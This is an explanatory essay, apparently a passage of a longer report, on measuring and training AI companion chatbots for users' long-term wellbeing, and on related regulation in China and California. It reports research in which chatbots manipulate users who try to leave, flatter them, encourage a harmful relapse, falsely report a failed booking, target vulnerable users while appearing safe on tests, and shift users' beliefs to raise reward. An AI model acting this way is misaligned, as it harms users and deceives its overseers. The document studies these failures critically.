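To validate a proxy, researchers must show that it predicts an outcome they care about. Suppose an app company wants to use the share of conversations flagged for dependency as an early warning of loneliness. It could recruit 5,000 consenting users, record their flags and loneliness in January, and measure their loneliness again in July. The flags are useful if adding them to January's loneliness and hours of use improves the prediction of July's loneliness. The company should then repeat the check with users whose data it didn't use to develop the measure.

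If a company flags users when their scores are unusually bad, those scores will probably improve later even if nobody helps. This is called regression to the mean. An unusually bad score is partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average. To find out whether a message about seeing friends helps flagged users, the company should therefore send it to a random half of them and compare the two halves.

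Even when a proxy predicts the outcome, a product change that improves the proxy may not improve the outcome. To find out whether reducing flags reduces loneliness, the company has to randomly assign users to different versions of the app and track both. The results below are invented.

| Change to the app | Flagged conversations | Loneliness six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests stopping for the night after midnight | 20% fewer | 0.06 SD lower |
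| Asks about the user's friends | 10% fewer | 0.03 SD lower |
| Avoids the phrases that trigger the classifier | 40% fewer | No difference |

After the first two experiments, the company might expect a 40% drop in flags to reduce loneliness by 0.12 SD. The third change breaks the pattern because it alters the chatbot's wording but not the relationship. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The danger is greatest when a company trains a model on the proxy, but it also arises when managers get bonuses for improving it. A chatbot could get users to mention friends more by asking about them in every conversation, even if users didn't contact their friends any more often.

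Companies can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of their targets and continuing to survey random users about their lives. They can also keep a random group of consenting users on the old version for six months after an update. Detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would take about 4,400 people in each group, which is far too many for most university researchers but a tiny share of a large product's users.

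### Privacy and consent

The most useful data about a relationship with an AI system are also among the most private. In its main product analysis, OpenAI ran classifiers on conversations without anyone reading them, and the researchers kept only the labels. This protects users' privacy from staff, but it also prevents researchers from checking surprising labels against what people said. The labels are sensitive too, because a company could use a record that someone is "potentially dependent" to protect that person or to decide how much to charge them.

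The OpenAI and MIT researchers believe that users should be told about experiments on emotional wellbeing and be able to choose whether to take part. This should presumably also apply to an A/B test that makes a chatbot warmer for some users. But a company that studies only volunteers will get biased results.

A reasonable compromise is to use automatic counts for all users, without attaching labels to names, and to ask a paid panel for permission to link their conversations to surveys over time. Panel members should be able to leave and have their data deleted, and the company should promise not to use the data for advertising or pricing. Friends and relatives who appear in the conversations haven't agreed to take part, so researchers should remove details that identify them.

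### What the law requires

China has the broader of two recent sets of rules. Five government agencies issued its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The measures, available in full in Japanese translation as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. They would cover the nurse's app but not an assistant that only helps with spreadsheets.

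Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists requirements including safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers may not give users' interaction data to third parties. This could protect privacy but also make independent research harder.

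California's law, *CA SB243*, is narrower. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on July 1, 2027. The office will publish data from the reports, and people injured because a company broke the law can sue. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

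| Duty | Place | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Not designing a service to replace social interaction | China | The purpose of the design |
| Taking measures against addiction | China | A safeguard aimed at an outcome |
| Assessing safety | China | Mainly safeguards |
| Reporting how often users were referred to crisis services | California | How often a safeguard was used |
| Reporting how the company handles suicidal thoughts | California | A safeguard |
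| Reminding minors to take breaks | California | A safeguard |

The Cyberspace Administration of China's (2025) draft would bar designs meant to replace social interaction, and this rule comes closest to addressing concerns about displacement. But it deals with what designers intend. An app could draw people away from their friends without anyone planning it, and a regulator would need data on users' social lives to find out. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison based on the Chinese draft, Xin (2026) argues that China treats artificial intimacy as a matter of social relationships and values, whereas American laws leave it to individual choice and intervene mainly to prevent extreme harm such as suicide.

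California's reports will reveal little about how users fare. If crisis referrals double, more users may be suicidal, the company may have become better at noticing them, or the app may have twice as many users. An earlier version of the bill would have produced more informative data. Companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to the California Legislature's analysis. They would also have had to submit to regular independent audits. A later analysis by the Legislature describes reports on referrals and procedures instead. Neither version would have required companies to find out whether users had become lonelier, more dependent or less likely to see their friends.

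## Training for reciprocity instead of engagement

How long people chat with a model is a poor measure of whether it does them good, so a company that reports this number gets a false picture of its users. Training the model on the same number also changes how it behaves, because replies that keep people chatting become more common regardless of their effect on the user.

Suppose the nurse types that he ought to get some sleep, and the companion app generates two possible replies, one that wishes him good night and one that hints at something the character has been meaning to tell him. He is more likely to answer the hint, so a company that treats an answer as a success will label the hint good and the good night bad. A second model, called a reward model, learns from millions of these labels to predict which replies people will answer. The company then uses the predictions to pick replies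 or retrain the chatbot. After many rounds, the chatbot may hint, ask questions and act hurt more often when people try to leave, although nobody at the company asked for that. Training on instant ratings can produce flattery in the same way, since people often prefer replies that agree with them.

### Chai Research's engagement rewards

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early example of this kind of reward. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled replies automatically from what users did next. In one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting and as unengaging if it was the last before they left. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The app then generated four replies to each message and showed the one scored highest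 by a reward model trained on these labels. Chai did not retrain the chatbot itself for these tests, but the researchers planned to later.

The first scheme counts the last reply of every conversation as a failure, even if the chatbot is just wishing the nurse good night. The table compares results over 30 days for three reward models and for no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
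|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | 23.6% longer | 12.1% more |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | 3.6% longer | 24.7% more |
| Both | 16.8% longer | 30.3% more |

Choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back a month later. Conversation length is therefore an unreliable guide even to retention, which the researchers say companies often try to maximise. In other tests, their reward models made conversations up to 70% longer. The researchers assumed that people who chat for longer are enjoying themselves, and did not measure how users fared.

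### Companions that resist goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times in each of six apps. Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others described the character grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this, though De Freitas advises the company that makes it.

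The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people sent 0.2 more messages on average and left within 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Chai's first labelling scheme would have counted a chatbot's reply as engaging even if it provoked an angry answer from the user.

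These results don't prove that engagement training made the apps clingy. The researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained their models, and a chatbot might also pick up such lines from romantic fiction or its character description. Chai, whose engagement rewards are public, had the lowest rate of the five.

### Flattery from instant ratings

The link between instant ratings and flattery is better documented. According to OpenAI, the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because trial users liked it. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in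 GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

In a controlled experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some of these users approved of replies that supported a harmful plan, such as taking drugs again. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging such plans. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through.

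The model also learned to single out users it could manipulate, even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful replies. It identified them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent, and it behaved normally with everyone else. Average ratings can therefore rise while a few vulnerable users get dangerous advice, which a company could easily miss if it tested the model only on typical users. The simulation doesn't show how many real people would rate harmful replies highly.

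### What reciprocity could mean

Reciprocity is give and take between two parties. For an AI system, it could mean several things.

| Meaning | Example | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest exchange: the AI gives honest responses and pushback as well as comfort | It tells the accountant that her message to her husband sounds contemptuous | Whether replies stay accurate when the user clearly wants agreement |
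| Fair return: the user gets lasting value for the time, money and confidences they give | After a year of nightly chats, the nurse is less lonely than he would otherwise have been | Wellbeing compared with what the person would have done instead |
| Give and take with people: the user stays able and willing to support others and compromise with them | The nurse still listens to his sister's troubles | Friends' and relatives' reports of the support they receive |

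An AI system can do well on one meaning and badly on another. A candid chatbot could still take up evenings the nurse would have spent with friends, and one that only comforts could be well worth a dying person's time.

To train for honest exchange, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that every developer offer at least one widely available, optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the AI acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. The AI would also separate support from endorsement. For example, it could recognise that the accountant is hurt without agreeing that her husband is selfish.

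Making the coaching mode optional respects users' choices, but those who would gain most from it may never switch it on. When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose, most preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

Research on human relationships is most relevant to give and take with people. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025), Smith, Bradbury and Karney apply more than 50 years of this research to chatbots. They accept that people can find chatbots' responses supportive, but argue that chatbots make only superficial requests, so users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them. The nurse might give up part of his day off to drive his sister to hospital, but his character never needs that kind of help. In *Chatbots and human-human relationships* (2026), Keeler and Murphy ask whether people will socialise less if a chatbot offers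 the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining one.

Some indirect evidence supports this concern. Among Character.AI users, those more willing to confide in chatbots had lower wellbeing, although confiding in people usually goes with higher wellbeing. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers suspect this is partly because chatbots can't share personal information in return. Their survey couldn't test this, and unhappy people may simply have more to confide.

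### Whether an AI without needs can reciprocate

None of the meanings of reciprocity in the table requires the AI to need anything. A doctor can be honest with a patient, and worth the patient's time, without the patient looking after the doctor. Under a definition that requires each party to meet the other's needs, an AI without needs can't reciprocate, because the nurse can't do it a favour.

The objection does limit what training can achieve. A chatbot can help the nurse rehearse an apology, but it can't give him the experience of sacrificing something for another person. He needs other people for that, so a developer can at most keep the chatbot from displacing them and perhaps make it easier for him to reach them.

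It would be a mistake to train the AI to simulate needs instead. The nurse's character might say it gets lonely while he is at work, and he would learn to look after it. One farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested was "I exist solely for you, remember?", followed by a plea to stay. Of the people who replied to it, 54% were polite and 21% reacted negatively. One participant reassured a pleading chatbot that "You have been more than enough". People would be caring about a need that doesn't exist, and the company could use their concern to keep them subscribed.

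Simulated feelings can also change what people believe about AI. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer models, whose replies included simulated emotion, made AI seem 11 points more conscious on a 100-point scale than the cooler ones did. They also strengthened people's belief that AI really is conscious by 5 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief a month later.

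An AI can ask something of its users without pretending to need it. It can ask the accountant how her husband would describe the argument, or ask her to write the first draft of her message herself. It can ask the nurse how his sister is and whether he has told her he was worried. These requests take effort from users, and they benefit the users themselves or people they know.

### Three training objectives

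Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether ambiguous signals mean a romantic interest has faded. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time. But repeating it over several weeks can delay the person from looking honestly at the situation, and rating each reply separately would not penalize the model for that.

Training on single replies maximises:

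J₁(π) = E[r(x, y)]

Here π is the policy (how the model chooses replies), x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and r is the rating given right after it. E is the average over users and conversations.

To train for a whole relationship, a developer would maximise:

J₂(π) = E[b(0) + γ·b(1) + γ²·b(2) + … + γᵀ·b(T)]

Here b(t) is the benefit to the user in period t, compared with a stated alternative, and T is the last period. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each period counts relative to the one before.

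A developer could also maximise J₂(π) subject to limits on dependency and displacement:

D(π) ≤ d and S(π) ≤ s

D is the number of extra users per 100 with harmful dependency, and S is the reduction in time spent with other people, in standard deviations. Both are relative to people without the AI. Their limits are d and s, and the warning thresholds proposed earlier would set d at 2 and s at 0.10.

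Suppose a company compares two policies over four quarters. The numbers are invented, and the benefits are in points on a wellbeing scale.

| | Policy A: flattering and clingy | Policy B: warm but candid |
|---|---|---|
| Average instant rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Benefit in first quarter | +4 | +1 |
| Benefit in second quarter | +1 | +2 |
| Benefit in third quarter | −1 | +3 |
| Benefit in fourth quarter | −2 | +3 |
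| Discounted total, with γ = 0.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Extra users with harmful dependency | 5 per 100 | 1 per 100 |
| Time with others | 0.15 SD less | 0.03 SD less |

A company that trains on instant ratings will choose policy A, but policy B has the higher discounted total. The total for A is 4 + 0.9×1 − 0.81×1 − 0.729×2 = 2.6, and for B it is 1 + 0.9×2 + 0.81×3 + 0.729×3 = 7.4.

The result depends on γ. A company that counts each quarter half as much as the one before (γ = 0.5) gets 4.0 for A and 3.1 for B, so A again scores higher. The limits rule out A whatever the value of γ, because A exceeds both of them. In practice, developers often turn limits into penalties, which they increase until the model stays within the limits.

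### Ratings given in hindsight

One way to look further ahead is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots this way. A larger language model simulated the outcomes and played a customer who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see which products had it. In ordinary training, the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, while in hindsight training the customer first made a choice and learned whether the product had the feature.

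The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one chatbot or the other.

| | Trained on instant ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the chatbots almost equally at first, but one chatbot had often led them to buy the wrong product. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot can raise an instant rating by inflating the customer's expectations, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution, so hindsight training removes the reward for exaggeration. Hindsight training also improved the model's scores on general tests of truthfulness and sycophancy.

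Personal advice is harder because nobody can look up the right answer. To simulate what happens after the accountant messages her husband, a model would have to guess his reaction from her description of him alone. Real hindsight ratings would avoid the guesswork but could bring the original problem back. The shopping chatbot was gone by the time people learned the outcome, but the accountant's AI assistant will still be there in six months and could persuade her that the separation was for the best.

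### Rewards over several turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded replies for how the rest of the conversation went. For each possible reply, a language model played the user for up to three more turns, and the researchers scored the whole conversation:

Reward = task success − length penalty + interactivity

They averaged this over several simulated continuations and trained the model to prefer replies with higher averages. It learned to ask useful questions, such as what tone an article should have, instead of writing a full draft that the user would have to correct. In a trial with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI's help, the trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

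This reward is very different from Chai's because its length penalty takes points from the model when the user has to read and write more. But the interactivity term, which another model scores, partly rewards engagement. That is harmless when the user wants a finished document, but in a companion app it could favour the hint that keeps the user talking over saying good night. Simulating three more turns also can't show whether the nurse will still be ringing his friends in the spring.

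### Predicting long-term outcomes

Developers could also predict long-term outcomes from early measures, using a method economists call a surrogate index. They would use past studies that recorded both to fit a formula that predicts the later outcome from the early measures. They could then apply that formula to a new experiment after a month instead of waiting a year.

Suppose past data show that each point of loneliness after one month predicts 0.6 points of loneliness after a year, and that each hour a day spent with other people predicts 4 points less. A new version of an app lowers loneliness by 1 point after a month but reduces time with others by half an hour a day. The index predicts that users would be 1.4 points lonelier after a year (−0.6 + 2.0), even though they were less lonely after the first month.

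Like any proxy, the index can fail when the product changes. An update that made users' friends seem dull by comparison could do harm that neither measure detects, so the developer would have to keep checking the index against real year-long results.

Anderson and colleagues suggest something similar for training. A "value model" would predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and the chatbot would receive that prediction as a reward along the way. A less demanding option is to score replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's perspective. A more demanding one is to collect later outcomes and train the model to prefer conversations that people regret less. They argue for these methods but report no training results.

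Similar techniques already work at scale for a different goal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest increased engagement and retention by basing recommendations partly on predictions of users' later behaviour, such as deeper sessions and new interests. Predicting later behaviour makes a system better at reaching its goal, so this helps users only if the goal is good for them.

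### Limits on changing preferences

An AI can raise a user's satisfaction by serving their preferences better or by changing those preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this with a mathematical model in which the AI's actions can change how a person judges later actions.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead scores highest by converting him. Planning further ahead can therefore make manipulation more rewarding. Planning less far ahead isn't safe either, because it can favour clickbait that pleases people now but loses their trust later.

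This matters for the relationship objective J₂ because if a developer measures each period's benefit by how satisfied users are at the time, the AI can raise the measured benefit by making users easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, five of which are shown in the table, and find problems with all eight.

| What the AI maximises | Main problem |
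|---|---|
| The person's satisfaction at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Approval by the person they become | Any influence counts as good if it wins approval in the end |
| Approval by the person they were at the start | The person can get stuck with preferences they would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction at each moment, as long as preferences change only as they would have without the AI | This also rules out welcome changes |
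| An outcome that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Suppose the nurse says just after his divorce that he never wants to date again. An AI that keeps following that preference might still be helping him avoid dating two years later. Under the strictest rule, the version of the nurse who wants a human partner and the version who is happy with his AI character would both have to find the app at least as good as no app. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so in practice the rule would probably often lead to doing nothing.

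Carroll and colleagues worked with theory and small examples and did not train a chatbot, but a developer could still use a looser version of the limit. The developer could measure users' goals and their wish for AI companionship before they start using the AI, compare any changes with those in a group without it, and investigate changes that users had said in advance they wouldn't want. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship, which this check would have caught.

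### What nobody has trained for yet

No published training run has optimised a chatbot for reciprocity as a whole or for how its users fare a year later. Liang and colleagues came closest to training for honest exchange, but they used simulated shoppers. Wu and colleagues trained for outcomes a few turns ahead. Anderson and colleagues also conclude that existing alignment work does not make long-term wellbeing a training target.

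Developers' stated aims go further than their published methods. Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance on Claude only if the person would endorse it on reflection, and OpenAI wants its models to support users' real-world relationships. But OpenAI's 2025 account of how it trains ChatGPT doesn't mention rewards based on what happens later in users' lives.

One obstacle is that the feedback is slow and sparse. If the nurse's app sends him 50 replies a night, it sends about 18,000 in a year, and a single wellbeing score at the end can't show which of them helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Chai could train a reward model on 24 million labelled replies because every reply got a label within minutes, but collecting as many year-end scores would take 24 million users.

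Developers should therefore use year-long outcomes mainly to choose between versions of a model, not to grade replies. They could train several versions on behaviour that people can judge immediately, such as being honest, letting users leave and comforting them without automatically agreeing. They would drop any version that exceeded the limits on dependency or displacement in a month-long trial, then compare the rest in a year-long trial. Even if they had replaced the model by then, they would know which behaviour to aim for in the next one.

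Adding break reminders or written instructions to behave differently can help without changing training, but Anderson and colleagues warn that these measures will continually conflict with the tendencies of a model trained for approval. Users can also talk a model out of its instructions, as Kirk and colleagues showed in simulations.

### Gaming and manipulation

Goodhart's law also applies to objectives that are better than engagement. A chatbot trained to minimise regret, for example, could learn to talk people out of their regrets. The safest outcome data therefore come from friends' reports and from surveys that the chatbot can't see or influence.

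Williams and colleagues tested two ways to prevent manipulation. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Developers who train on user feedback should therefore also check how the model treats small groups of vulnerable users.

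### Pushing people towards unsafe relationships

Rewarding a chatbot when users spend more time with other people could put some users in danger. If a woman who has left a violent husband and is living alone goes back to him, her time with others rises and her loneliness score may fall for a few weeks, so a chatbot trained on those measures could learn to encourage reconciliation. Similarly, a chatbot trained to push back might tell someone to apologise to a colleague who bullies them, because it has learned that users usually overlook their own faults.

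The limit on displacement should therefore apply to averages across many users and never be a target for one person. Developers should reward contact that the user wants and feels safe with, and test models on conversations about violence and control. The AI should find out whether repairing a relationship is safe before suggesting it. Some people have nobody to call, so instead of suggesting they call a friend, the AI could suggest a local group or keep them company that evening.

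### Lost revenue

A company may earn less from a chatbot that helps people need it less. Suppose an app makes 10 cents in advertising for each hour of use, so the nurse's 30 hours a month bring in $3. If a more candid version leads him to spend some evenings with friends instead, and his use drops to 20 hours, the company loses a third of that income. With a flat monthly subscription, it would earn the same and spend less on computing, provided he didn't cancel. Subscriptions create less pressure to prolong conversations than advertising does, but they still give the company a reason to make leaving hard.

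Treating users well can also protect revenue. In the final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app, speak badly of it, and see the company as legally liable. These effects were largest for coercive or needy language. A company concerned about its reputation may therefore drop the crudest tactics and keep subtler ones, such as hinting that the app has one more thing to say.

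Anderson and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they optimise each mode of a chatbot for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Auditors could then check the chatbot's behaviour against the stated goal, and a health service could refuse to pay for chatbots optimised for engagement.
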